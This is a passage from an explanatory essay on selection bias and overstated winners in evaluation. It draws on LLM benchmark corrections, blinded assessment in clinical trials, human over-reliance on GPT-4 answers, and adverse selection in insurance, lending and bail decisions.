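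Their correction needs no new tasks because it estimates luck from the existing results. For SWE-bench Verified, it draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranks all the entries on that sample. It then records how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same entry's score on all 500 tasks. It repeats this 5,000 times, averages the differences, and scales the average down because a 500-task test is less noisy than a 268-task one.

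Each draw keeps all the entries' results on a task together, which accounts for entries that tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) studied the selection of prompts, the texts that tell a model what to do, and found that the winner's score was overstated by up to 8.8 points when 100 prompts were compared on 100 items. The prompts were so alike that a pool of 105 to 111 behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. A correction that ignored this similarity and treated them all as independent lowered the winner's score so much that leaving it uncorrected would have been better.

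Xu and colleagues tested their method by ranking the entries on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring the winner on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after it. The correction was less reliable on benchmarks with few tasks. On one 50-task benchmark, it removed 4.6 points of a 7.8-point overstatement, and on another it removed 5.9 points when the overstatement was 4.4.

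### Splitting, cross-fitting and shrinkage

Suppose a company tests several versions of its report-writing system on 200 tasks, and each version gets about half of them right. A score based on all 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. There are three common ways for the company to avoid reporting a winning score that is partly luck as if it were all quality.

In **data splitting**, the company chooses the version that scores highest on 100 tasks and reports that version's score on the other 100. The reported score is unbiased, but its standard error rises to 5 points. The company is also less likely to choose the best version with 100 tasks than with 200.

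In **cross-fitting**, the company chooses on the first half of the tasks and grades on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two grades. Every task contributes to the grading, which recovers much of the precision lost by splitting. Each choice still uses only half of the tasks, but if the company splits them into five parts instead of two, it can choose on 160 tasks and grade on the other 40, repeating this five times so that each part is used once for grading.

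The average describes the company's way of choosing, not a particular version. If the same version scores best on both halves, the cross-fitted grade is that version's score on all 200 tasks, including any luck that helped it get chosen. The method is right on average because on other occasions different versions score best on the two halves, and the grades are then lower. A company that wants an unbiased score for the version it is about to release still needs tasks that had no part in choosing it.

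**Shrinkage.** The company uses all 200 tasks both to choose a version and to report its score, then shrinks the winner's lead over the average version by the share of the variance that is noise, as in the previous section. Chance alone gives a variance of about 12 here (3.5 squared), so if the versions' scores have a variance of 24, the company halves the lead. This needs no extra tasks, but it depends on an accurate noise estimate.

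In Hu and Tang's loops, shrinkage removed almost all of the average bias but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. It overcorrected on TREC, where the early gains were real, and undercorrected on the other tasks. Reusing the same items gave all the candidates in a round a shared error, which doesn't show up in the differences between them.

Xu and colleagues compared such corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew each entry's true score. These are the errors in the winner's score, in percentage points:

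| Correction | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Random draws from the tasks | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Repeated half-splits left the least bias, but their estimate of the winner's luck varied more across benchmarks, so the random-draw method had a slightly smaller typical error. Shrinkage did worst, probably because it fits a single distribution to all 173 entries. The weakest entries are far below the leaders, so almost all of the variation looks real and the method barely adjusts the top scores.

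Splitting the test questions also shows how much of a tuned prompt's apparent advantage is luck. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two search methods to find prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. They froze a shortlist of prompts for each model and search budget, then compared ways of reporting the shortlist's performance on separate questions. Choosing the best prompt and reporting its score on the same questions gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Their own method divides the questions at random ten times, each time using one part to weight the prompts and the other to grade them. Its results stayed within 0.2 points of the reference value.

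These figures make same-data reporting look worse than it is. The reference value is the expected accuracy of a "soft" rule, which picks prompts at random with better odds for those that score higher, rather than the winning prompt's true accuracy. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues used, a prompt that scores ten points higher than another is only about 11% more likely to be picked, so the rule picks almost at random. Much of the 3.1 points may therefore be a real benefit of choosing the best prompt, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes this benefit with the overstatement. In a more useful comparison, they chose the top prompt on one part of the questions and graded it on the rest, averaging over ten splits. The result was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than with same-data reporting. The overstatement was probably no larger than that, because choosing on fewer questions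 also picks slightly worse prompts.

### When the same data can do both jobs

Splitting wastes data, which matters when each recording requires a volunteer and an expensive scanner, but splitting isn't always necessary. Makin and Orban de Xivry consider selection legitimate if the result would be independent of the selection criterion when there is no real effect. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, work out one such case for recordings of electrical brain activity.

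A researcher wants to know whether the brain responds more strongly in one condition than in another, but doesn't know exactly when the response will occur. Bowman and colleagues describe two nearly identical experiments in which one response peaked about 200 milliseconds later in the second than in the first. A time window fixed in advance could easily miss it. They propose averaging the trials from both conditions, finding the peak of that average, and testing the difference between the conditions there. Noise that raises the average makes a peak more likely to be chosen, but it doesn't indicate which condition is higher.

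This works only if the average gives each trial equal weight. Let A and B be the two conditions' mean responses at one moment, from N₁ and N₂ trials, and let σ² be the noise variance of a single trial. If the average gives weight w to A and 1 − w to B, then:

cov(wA + (1 − w)B, A − B) = wσ²/N₁ − (1 − w)σ²/N₂

This is zero when w = N₁/(N₁ + N₂), which is the weight A gets if the researcher averages all the trials together. With 10 trials in A and 90 in the other condition, w should be 0.1. A researcher who instead averages the two condition means, so that w is 0.5, will tend to choose moments when noise raises the mean of the 10 trials, and A will then look stronger even if the conditions don't differ. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had listed equal numbers of trials as a requirement, but the formula shows that correct weighting is enough.

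The other requirements are harder to relax. The noise must be the same in both experimental conditions. The proof also assumes that trials don't influence one another, although simulations with a simple form of carry-over between trials showed no added bias. Finally, the researcher must fix the selection rule in advance and choose by the height of the peak, not its statistical significance. A significance statistic is larger where the noise happens to be underestimated, and the same underestimate would inflate the later test.

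When these conditions hold, the gain can be substantial. In 40 simulated data sets with a real effect, Bowman and colleagues' method detected the effect 25 times. A standard method, which searches the whole recording and corrects for the size of the search, detected it 14 times. The simulation suited their method because the response peaked at the same time in both experimental conditions. If a response is positive in one condition and negative in the other, the two cancel in the average, and their method may never test that part of the recording.

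A company comparing two versions of its AI system could do something similar. If both versions attempt the same tasks, it could drop the topics on which their combined pass rate is close to 0% or 100%, then compare the versions on the rest. Dropping the topics on which the new version did worse would be circular. This approach doesn't fix a selection metric that uses the same scores for choosing and grading. It helps decide which topics to compare the versions on, but a selection metric has to measure whether the chosen item is better. Because the chooser picked that item for its higher score, the score may partly reflect luck, so the company still needs separate test items or a correction for luck.

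### New items, same grader

All of these methods address errors that depend on which items happened to be in the test, but not errors that the grader makes on every item. If the company's AI judge overrates long reports, it will do so on both halves of the tasks, and with more tasks the scores from the two halves will agree even more closely. In the earlier formula, splitting removes the part of cov(e, u) that comes from luck in which items were drawn and leaves the part that comes from the judge's bias.

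Hu and Tang largely avoided this problem because their tasks had answer keys, but some of the leaderboards that Xu and colleagues corrected have none. On WildBench, GPT-4o scored the answers to 988 prompts, and the correction for the top model was only 0.09 points. Xu and colleagues take the judge's scores as given, so the small correction means the model would probably do about as well on new prompts with the same judge. If GPT-4o overrates something about that model's style, both the original and corrected scores include the error.

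## Clinical trials with and without blinded assessors

New test items don't help if the grader knows which items the chooser picked. In medical trials, an assessor who knows which patients had the new treatment may expect them to do better, and researchers have measured how this knowledge affects grades. Randomised trials hide two things, each from a different person, and only one has an exact counterpart in a selection metric.

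### Hiding the schedule and hiding the treatment

Allocation concealment means that whoever enrols a patient can't foresee which treatment the patient will get. Suppose a trial alternates between a new treatment and an old one. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new treatment can hold back a very sick patient until the following day, so the two groups differ before treatment starts. Wood, Egger and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials*, count alternation as inadequate for this reason. They accept numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes or allocation by a central office.

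Blinded outcome assessment comes later in a trial and means that whoever grades the outcome doesn't know which treatment the patient had. This is often possible even when patients inevitably know their own treatment. In a trial of surgery against radiotherapy, for example, a committee can determine the cause of each death from medical records without knowing which treatment the patient had.

CONSORT (2025), the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, has separate items for allocation concealment and blinding. Researchers report how they concealed the allocation sequence and whether the staff who enrolled patients had access to it. They also report who was blinded after assignment and how. The checklist covers only reporting, so a trial that reports having no blinding still complies with it. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, who wrote the guide to the checklist, warn against using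 it to score a trial's quality.

Blinded assessment carries over directly to a selection metric if the grader, who acts as the assessor, doesn't know which reports the chooser picked. Concealment applies to the staff who run the comparison rather than to the chooser, who is supposed to use information about quality. Suppose the supplier company grades one report per task, using the forwarded report on some tasks and a random one from the pool on others. An employee who knows the schedule could put the easy tasks in the forwarded group, which would make the choosing look useful even if the system chose at random. Blinding the grader wouldn't help, because the forwarded reports really would be better. Grading both a forwarded and a random report from every task prevents this, as long as nobody can influence the random draw.

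### The same patients, graded twice

The most direct way to measure the effect of blinding is to have blinded and unblinded assessors grade the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) includes 21 trials with usable data of this kind, covering 4,391 patients. Most tested surgery or another procedure, and most outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

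They compared the two sets of grades with a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's. In this invented trial, the unblinded assessors pass ten more treated patients than the blinded ones do:

| Assessors | Failures among 100 treated patients | Failures among 100 controls | Odds ratio |
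|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Unblinded | 30 | 50 | 0.43 |

Dividing the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one gives 0.64. A value below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The pooled result in the 21 real trials was also 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe as exaggerating the odds ratio by 36%. The apparent reduction in failures can change by a different percentage. In the invented trial, it doubles from 10 percentage points to 20.

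A few wrong grades are enough to bias a trial's result. In the invented example, the assessors disagree about only 10 of 200 patients. In the real trials, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and changing a median of 3% of the grades would have removed the bias. Most disagreements were presumably ordinary errors in both directions. High agreement between blinded and unblinded graders is therefore weak evidence that knowing the choice did not bias the grades.

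The unblinded assessors were lenient towards all patients, but more so towards treated ones. They recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. General leniency mostly cancels when the two groups are compared, but the extra leniency towards treated patients doesn't.

The pattern is similar for outcomes scored on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). Blinded assessors found a benefit of 0.34, so the exaggeration was 68% (14% to 230%). That interval is wide partly because the percentage comes from dividing by a small, uncertain number. The absolute figure is steadier, and it agrees with the result for yes-or-no outcomes. A standard conversion, which multiplies the logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π,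 turns that result of 0.64 into 0.25 standard deviations.

By 2024, researchers had found 66 trials of either kind, with 9,451 patients. The 43 trials that had the necessary data, with 7,055 patients, gave a pooled ratio of odds ratios of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92). This collection draws on the earlier ones, so it is a larger sample but not an independent confirmation.

If graders of supplier reports favoured those marked "selected" by 0.2 standard deviations, a chooser that picked at random would appear to achieve a gain of 0.2, and one that did slightly worse than random would still appear to succeed. Subtracting 0.2 would not be a reliable correction. The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across the 21 trials, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor. In one trial, which compared a new pill with the intravenous version of the same drug, the unblinded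 assessors favoured the old version. The direction of the bias depends on what the assessors believe, which can vary between trials.

This design has a weakness, since the two sets of assessors differed in more than blinding in all 21 trials. In one trial of a wrinkle filler, for example, a clinician inspected the patients' faces in person while three blinded evaluators looked at photographs. Such differences could explain why the assessors disagreed, but it is harder to see why they would so often favour the new treatment.

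### Blinded trials compared with unblinded ones

Very few trials have both blinded and unblinded assessors grade the same patients. A more common method is to take meta-analyses, which pool several trials of the same treatment, and check whether the trials with unblinded assessors in each one showed larger benefits than those with blinded assessors.

Wood and colleagues compared trials with and without blinding, using 746 trials from 76 meta-analyses. For subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93), close to the figure from patients graded twice. For objective outcomes, such as deaths and laboratory measurements, it was 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10). This fits the idea that knowing the treatment biases grades only when grading requires judgment. However, many trials counted as blinded only because their reports used the phrase "double blind", which can refer to patients, doctors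 or assessors. The bias could therefore have come from patients who knew their treatment and reported feeling better.

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, separated these groups. Of the 142 meta-analyses (1,153 trials) in their data set, 46 (397 trials) covered blinded assessors and subjective outcomes. In these, trials with unblinded assessors found no larger benefits on average than trials with blinded ones (ratio of odds ratios 1.01, 95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). More subjective outcomes didn't show more bias. The ratio was 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgment, 1.05 for a moderate amount and 1.10 for a lot, but these estimates were too imprecise to show a trend. They also found no average effect of blinding patients or healthcare staff, and they write that the results surprised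 them.

Other studies have also reported null results. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* reviews 80 studies that compare trials in this way. For yes-or-no outcomes, 5 of 15 studies found significantly larger effects where double blinding was poor or unclear. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covers side effects instead of benefits, and reports a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) for unblinded assessors across 858 trials. An insensitive method can't easily explain that result, because the same study found differences when patients (0.64) or healthcare staff (0.68) were unblinded, in an analysis that excluded trials with no recorded events.

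### Why the two designs can disagree

Trials with blinded assessors differ from other trials in many ways. In the data of Moustgaard and colleagues, the odds that a trial had adequate allocation concealment were three times as high if its assessors were blinded. Such differences would usually make a lack of blinding look more harmful than it is. Other differences could hide the harm. For example, trials that imitate everyday practice may blind assessors less often and also find smaller benefits, because they admit a wider range of patients and don't ensure that everyone takes the treatment. Adjusting for concealment, missing data and trial size, one at a time, hardly changed the result, but unrecorded differences can't be adjusted for.

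One finding suggests that such hidden differences matter. Wood and colleagues found that poor allocation concealment was associated with exaggerated benefits much more for subjective outcomes (0.69) than for objective ones (0.91). Yet concealment affects who enters each group, before anyone assesses an outcome. If sicker patients end up in the control group, that group should have more deaths as well as more reported pain. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that the effect of concealment shouldn't, in theory, depend on how subjective the outcome is. When it does, the cause may be some other difference between the trials.

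Errors in recording who was blinded also pull the ratio towards 1. Moustgaard and colleagues read the trial reports and wrote to some of the researchers, but they often had to infer blinding from indirect evidence, and an assessor who starts out blind may guess the treatment later. Suppose the true ratio is 0.71, a third of the trials classed as unblinded had blinded assessors, and a fifth of those classed as blinded did not. The observed ratio would then be about 0.85. Such errors could explain part of the gap, but only a great many of them could turn 0.71 into 1.01.

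The two designs also cover different trials. Researchers may use two sets of assessors because they expect bias, in which case double grading would overstate the bias in trials generally. Comparisons between trials leave out any topic on which every trial was blinded, and those may be the topics where researchers consider blinding most important. A modest average bias would fit both results, since the interval from double grading (0.55 to 0.92) overlaps with that of Moustgaard and colleagues (0.86 to 1.18).

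Double grading gives better evidence on whether knowing the treatment changes an assessor's grades, because it compares grades for the same patients. It can't show how much bias there is in a typical trial. Comparisons between trials cover far more of medicine, but they can't separate the effect of the assessor's knowledge from other differences between the trials. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that double grading gives strong evidence of considerable bias in some settings, but say it is unclear what those settings have in common. They recommend that trials keep blinding assessors where possible.

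Double grading is the closer model for a selection metric. A company can compare blind and informed grades of the same reports from human graders, as *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* suggests for AI judges. Assigning graders at random to work blind or informed would avoid the problem with the wrinkle-filler trial. Until a company has done this, the null result is a poor reason to skip blinding, because removing a label from a report takes almost no effort.

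### Graders who know what the AI concluded

A grader who doesn't know which report the system forwarded may still know what the system concluded. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how knowing an AI system's conclusion affects people who check its work. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation, which they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new probability. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a third probability.

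GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also received a list of AI-written suggestions for what to look up. They would have done as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, their confidence in its answer rose when they read it and rose again after they tried to check it. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research had some value.

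Some deference to a system that is right three times out of four is reasonable. The second rise is harder to justify. People who weigh evidence correctly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but on average, good research should make them less confident in wrong answers. The participants' written explanations suggest what went wrong. Many searched for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing they recognised as a contradiction, and took this as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". In a specialised field, a layperson may find nothing because they don't know where to look.

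An earlier experiment by the same team let 192 people question GPT-3.5 freely. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people working with it were right 69%. When another group also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, they reached 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

Neither experiment measures the effect of blinding, because no group did the research without seeing the AI's answer. Both were also limited to non-experts and difficult questions. But they suggest that asking graders for a first opinion isn't enough. Participants in the main experiment gave a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, and this didn't protect them. In the supplier example, a stronger precaution would be for the grader to investigate the supplier before reading any of the reports. Even that might not be enough if the grader can guess what the system would say,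 a possibility that Recchia and colleagues raise and recommend testing for.

### When the choice is part of the grade

Blinding also fails if someone later combines the blind grade with the choice, even if each assessor worked blind. This causes incorporation bias, as in the brain-shunt study, where the test under study formed part of the reference standard.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a worthless new test comes out positive for a random 20% of people. In a separate examination, a doctor who never sees the test results finds 80 of the 100 sick patients and raises no false alarms. The researchers then count a patient as sick if either the test or the examination is positive, hoping to miss fewer cases. The test is positive for 200 patients and the examination adds 64 more, so 264 patients count as sick under this reference standard. Measured against it, the test finds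 76% of cases and never raises a false alarm. The test actually finds 20% of cases, and 180 of its 200 positive results are wrong.

A company would make the same mistake if it averaged a blind reviewer's grade with the system's own score to use all the available information. The average contains half of the chooser's error, which was enough to hide adverse selection in the earlier worked example. The reviewer's grades alone would have shown it.

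A second assessment can depend on the first in less visible ways. Some trials have a blinded committee review the verdicts of unblinded clinicians. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded these trials because the committee often knows the clinician's verdict or reviews only cases where the clinician reported an event. A committee that sees only reported events can reject false alarms but can't find events the clinician missed. Similarly, a senior reviewer who reads only the reports that a first reviewer flagged can't correct that reviewer's excessive trust in the unflagged ones.

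### What a blind grader can still see

Removing the label doesn't blind assessors if they can tell from the item itself which treatment was given. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left out trials in which X-rays showed ceramic material that only the treated patients had. Researchers can sometimes remove such clues. In one study that Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite, researchers digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant, and surgeons rated the images as reliably as before. For their own review, Hróbjartsson and colleagues also blanked out every passage in the trial reports that compared blinded with unblinded results before colleagues scored the trials for features that might explain the bias.

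Written reports are harder to mask. If the system tends to forward long reports with many headings, a grader may soon learn to recognise the system's choices. An editor could put all the reports into one format, but shortening the long ones might remove evidence that made them better. The company can at least test whether graders can guess which reports the system chose, as the section on building a metric explains.

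Blinding also doesn't remove errors that the chooser and the grader share. This matters less in a trial, because patients are assigned to treatment at random. An assessor who overrates cheerful patients will overrate about as many in each group, unless the treatment itself makes people cheerful. A chooser, however, picks reports with the features it favours, and a blind grader who favours the same features will overrate those reports even without knowing that they were chosen. An AI judge can likewise favour its own output even when that output is unlabelled.

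## Field experiments and natural experiments on selection

Medical researchers can assign patients to treatments at random and hide the assignment from whoever grades the outcome. Insurers, banks and courts usually can't, because somebody has to choose, and the choice affects the outcome being graded. Buying full insurance may make a driver less careful. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Blinding the grader solves neither problem, so economists look for cases in which chance determines part of the choice.

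### Do people with more insurance claim more?

An insurer sorts drivers into classes by what it knows about them, such as age and type of car, and charges everyone in a class the same price. If some drivers know they are more likely to crash than others in their class, full cover is worth more to them, so they should buy it more often. The drivers with full cover would then be riskier than the class as a whole, a problem called adverse selection.

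*Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000) proposed a way to check this, which economists now call the positive correlation test. The test uses everything the insurer knows about a driver to predict, in two separate equations, whether the driver buys extra cover and whether the driver has an accident. If drivers who buy more cover than predicted also have more accidents than predicted, they are riskier in a way that the insurer's classes miss. Another version sorts drivers into cells with identical characteristics and checks within each cell whether accidents are more common among those with more cover.

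The test can mislead if the researcher knows less than the insurer. Suppose the insurer charges sports car owners more, and these owners also tend to buy extra cover. A researcher without data on cars will find a correlation, even though the insurer has already allowed for it in the price. Cohen and Siegelman (2009), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, point out that several early studies had this weakness.

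Claims are also a poor measure of accidents, because the policy determines which accidents lead to a claim. A driver with a 200-euro deductible will claim for a 300-euro dent, but an equally careful driver with a 500-euro deductible won't. In an Israeli study, Alma Cohen therefore counted only losses large enough for customers with either a low or a high deductible to claim. Since people often don't bother to claim for a loss just above their deductible, she also repeated the analysis with losses at least twice the higher deductible.

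Chiappori and Salanié applied five versions of their test to about 6,000 French drivers with one to three years' experience and found no correlation in any version. Cohen found none among Israeli beginners either, but among drivers with more than three years' experience, those who chose the lower threshold made 36% more claims on average. A difference remained after she adjusted for everything the insurer knew. Experienced drivers have had time to learn how risky they are. They could also hide what they had learned, because Israeli insurers at the time couldn't check a new customer's record with other companies, and customers with bad records were more likely to switch.

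Other results also depend on the setting. In *Asymmetric information in insurance*, Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues did find a positive correlation in a French data set. *Selection in car insurance when claims are heterogeneous* reports that results differed by type of extra cover within a single Italian data set. Cohen and Siegelman conclude that researchers should ask where adverse selection exists in insurance rather than whether it exists.

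### What the correlation can't separate

Even a clear correlation has two possible causes. The gap in accidents between drivers with full cover and drivers with basic cover is:

gap = gap if everyone had basic cover + effect of full cover on those who bought it

Selection accounts for the gap that would remain if everyone had basic cover. The rest is what economists call moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else bears the cost. These invented cases, in accidents per 100 drivers, show how the two can combine:

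| What the drivers do | Gap from selection | Effect of the cover | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier drivers buy full cover | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Drivers with full cover become careless | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Cautious drivers buy full cover, then take less care | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Neither risk nor care depends on the cover | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The insurer sees only the last column, so it can't tell whether to screen its customers better or give them stronger reasons to drive carefully. If the gap is zero, it can't tell whether there is anything to fix.

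A zero can be misleading even without moral hazard. Suppose that 200 drivers in a class of 1,000 buy full cover because they know they are risky, and 20% of them crash. Another 200 buy it because they are cautious, and 5% of them crash. The remaining 600 buy basic cover and crash at a rate of 12.5%, the same as the average for the 400 with full cover. The test correctly finds no selection effect on average, but the insurer would be wrong to conclude that its customers know nothing it doesn't. Gan, Huang and Mayer warn in *A Simple Test of Private Information in the Insurance Markets* that the test fails for this reason when buyers differ in their attitude to risk. They apply an alternative test to long-term care insurance, where earlier research had found direct evidence of private information.

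Moral hazard is a less plausible explanation in some markets, such as annuities. An annuity pays its owner an income for life, so the insurer loses money on customers who live long. According to Cohen and Siegelman, men who chose to buy one in the United States and Britain died at about two-thirds the rate of all men their age. Buying an annuity is unlikely to improve anyone's health that much. Some of the difference may arise because richer people live longer and are more likely to buy annuities, but that is still selection. For loans and car insurance, researchers need an experiment to separate selection from the effect of the contract.

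### An experiment with two interest rates

Lenders have the same problem. Borrowers who pay high interest may default more often because a high rate attracts people who don't expect to repay, or because the payments are harder to keep up with. To separate these explanations, Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, worked with a South African lender whose small loans typically lasted four months and charged about 200% a year. In 2003 the lender mailed offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. Each letter stated an interest rate that the researchers had drawn at random between 3.25% a month and the client's normal rate, which was at most 11.75% a month.

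Of these clients, 5,028 (8.7%) applied and 4,348 got a loan. Loan officers decided whether to lend, and how much, without knowing the experimental rates. Only then did a computer reveal the contract rate, also random, which in 41% of cases was lower than the rate in the letter. It was never higher. With just a high and a low rate, there are three kinds of borrower:

| Group | Rate in the letter | Rate in the contract |
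|---|---|---|
| A | High | High |
| B | High | Low |
| C | Low | Low |

Groups B and C repay on identical terms, but the people in B had accepted a high rate and those in C a low one. Any difference in their defaults comes from who accepted. Groups A and B both accepted the high rate, so any difference in defaults between them comes from the repayment terms. Ordinary lending records contain only A and C, and comparing them mixes both effects.

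The design depends on the contract rate being a surprise. If clients had known a lower rate was coming, some would have applied because of it, and groups A and B would have contained different people. Karlan and Zinman found that neither applications nor approvals were related to the contract rate, and nobody turned down an approved loan. Once the paperwork was complete, they also surprised a random 47% of clients with an offer to keep their contract rate on new loans for a year as long as they repaid on time. The offer gave these clients a stronger reason to repay the current loan without changing who had taken it.

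The estimates below are changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The interest rate rows show the effect of raising the monthly rate by one point.

| | Share of debt overdue | Share of months in arrears | Loans sent to collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average among borrowers | 9 | 22 | 12 |
| Higher rate in the letter (who accepts) | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.2 (0.3) | +0.7 (0.5) |
| Higher rate in the contract (terms) | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.6 (0.3) | +0.1 (0.5) |
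| Promise of cheap future loans (terms) | −1.9 (1.0) | −2.8 (1.1) | −2.5 (1.2) |

The promise of cheap future loans reduced default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure, which is the main reason Karlan and Zinman report strong evidence of moral hazard. The evidence for selection is weaker, because the estimates for the rate in the letter all point towards adverse selection but none is statistically significant. The evidence on the contract rate is hardly better. On an index combining the three measures, the two rates have almost the same effect (0.015 and 0.014 standard deviations, each with a standard error of 0.011).

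The evidence of selection is weak, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that selection itself is weak. An interest rate 3.5 percentage points higher in the letter, about the size of the average discount, would raise the share of loans sent to collection by roughly 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to +6. Since 12% of loans went to collection, the data are compatible both with no selection and with selection that raises that share by half.

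The experiment also included only former clients who had repaid before, so the lender had already screened out many of the bad risks. It wrote to 3,000 strangers too, but only one borrowed. People may accept a high rate because their plans are risky or because they don't intend to try hard to repay. Comparing B with C can't separate these motives, which could even offset each other.

The experiment shows how the mix of borrowers changes with the offer, but a selection metric would also need to compare borrowers with the 91% of clients who ignored the letter, and nobody can observe whether those clients would have repaid. A company that judges supplier reports by how the resulting contracts turn out has more control over its pool. It can act on the forwarded report in some cases and on a random one in others, and keep the managers who run the contracts from learning which was which, so that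 their effort can't depend on how the report was chosen.

### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

A court that grants bail releases the defendant until trial and, like the lender described earlier, finds out who reoffends only among the people it releases. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) study this selective labels problem in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. Collecting data on more released defendants doesn't solve it, and neither does adjusting for the recorded facts if the judge also reacted to something unrecorded, such as how the defendant behaved in court. Studying only released defendants can even create false patterns through the collider bias described earlier.

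Releasing some defendants at random would solve the problem, much as video and music services can show some items at random, but no court is likely to agree to it. Many courts do something almost as useful, however, when they assign cases to judges by rota or by lot. Some judges are stricter than others, so whether a borderline defendant goes free depends partly on luck. Suppose a court sends 100 defendants to each of two judges at random:

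| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 80 |
| Released and reoffended | 6 | 14 |
| Reoffending rate among the released | 10% | 17.5% |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 40 | 20 |

Apart from sampling error, both groups of 100 contain the same number of people who would reoffend if released. The strict judge's cases alone put that number between 6 and 46, because anywhere from none to all of the 40 detained defendants might have reoffended. The lenient judge's cases narrow the range to between 14 and 34.

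This is enough to show that the strict judge chooses well. Of the defendants this judge released, 10% reoffended, which is 4 to 24 points lower than the pool's rate. The strict judge's own record couldn't have shown this, because it only places the pool's rate between 6% and 46%, a range that includes 10%. The lenient judge's rate of 17.5% could still be better or worse than the pool's. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest possible ranges of this kind for any number of judges and use them to train prediction rules.

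Estimating a single number instead of a range requires stronger assumptions. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then the 20 extra defendants the lenient judge releases commit the 8 extra crimes, a rate of 40%. This assumption, called monotonicity, fails if, for example, the strict judge is harsher on theft but more forgiving of drug offences. Even if it holds, the 40% describes only defendants whose release depends on which judge they get.

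Chen and colleagues show when that figure would also be right for the whole pool. Let Y be 1 if a defendant would reoffend when released, D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and Z stand for the judge. Among defendants with the same recorded features, the formula is:

share who would reoffend = cov(DY, Z) / cov(D, Z)

In the example this gives 8/20, or 40%, which is impossible because the pool's rate can't be higher than 34%. The formula works only if defendants' risk is unrelated to how much the choice of judge affects their chance of release. Judges who release the safest defendants first violate this condition, since the choice of judge then affects release only for riskier defendants. Chen and colleagues call the condition overly strong, so they also derive ranges.

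### Leaving out the case at hand

Real courts may have dozens of judges, and researchers have to estimate how lenient each one is. The obvious measure, the share of defendants the judge released, includes the defendant under study, whose release may have depended on facts the researcher can't see. The measure was meant to supply random variation, but it then partly reflects the judge's choice about that defendant.

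Counting a defendant's own case in the judge's measured leniency distorts the measure most when each judge has few cases. Suppose all judges are equally lenient, so the assignment has no effect. With five cases per judge, a defendant's release still correlates at 0.45 with the judge's measured leniency, because the defendant's own case makes up a fifth of the measure. With n cases, the correlation is 1/√n. A researcher would wrongly conclude that released defendants tended to have more lenient judges.

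*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains how this affects studies that estimate a decision's effect on people by comparing the outcomes of those who got lenient and strict decision-makers. Including each person's own case when measuring leniency pulls the result towards a naive comparison of people who got a favourable decision with those who didn't. As a rule of thumb, the remaining bias is the naive comparison's bias divided by the F statistic, which measures how much the decision-makers differ compared with what chance alone would produce. If the naive comparison is off by 10 points and F is 5, the study is still off by about 2. When the decision-makers don't really differ, F is close to 1 and almost all of the bias remains.

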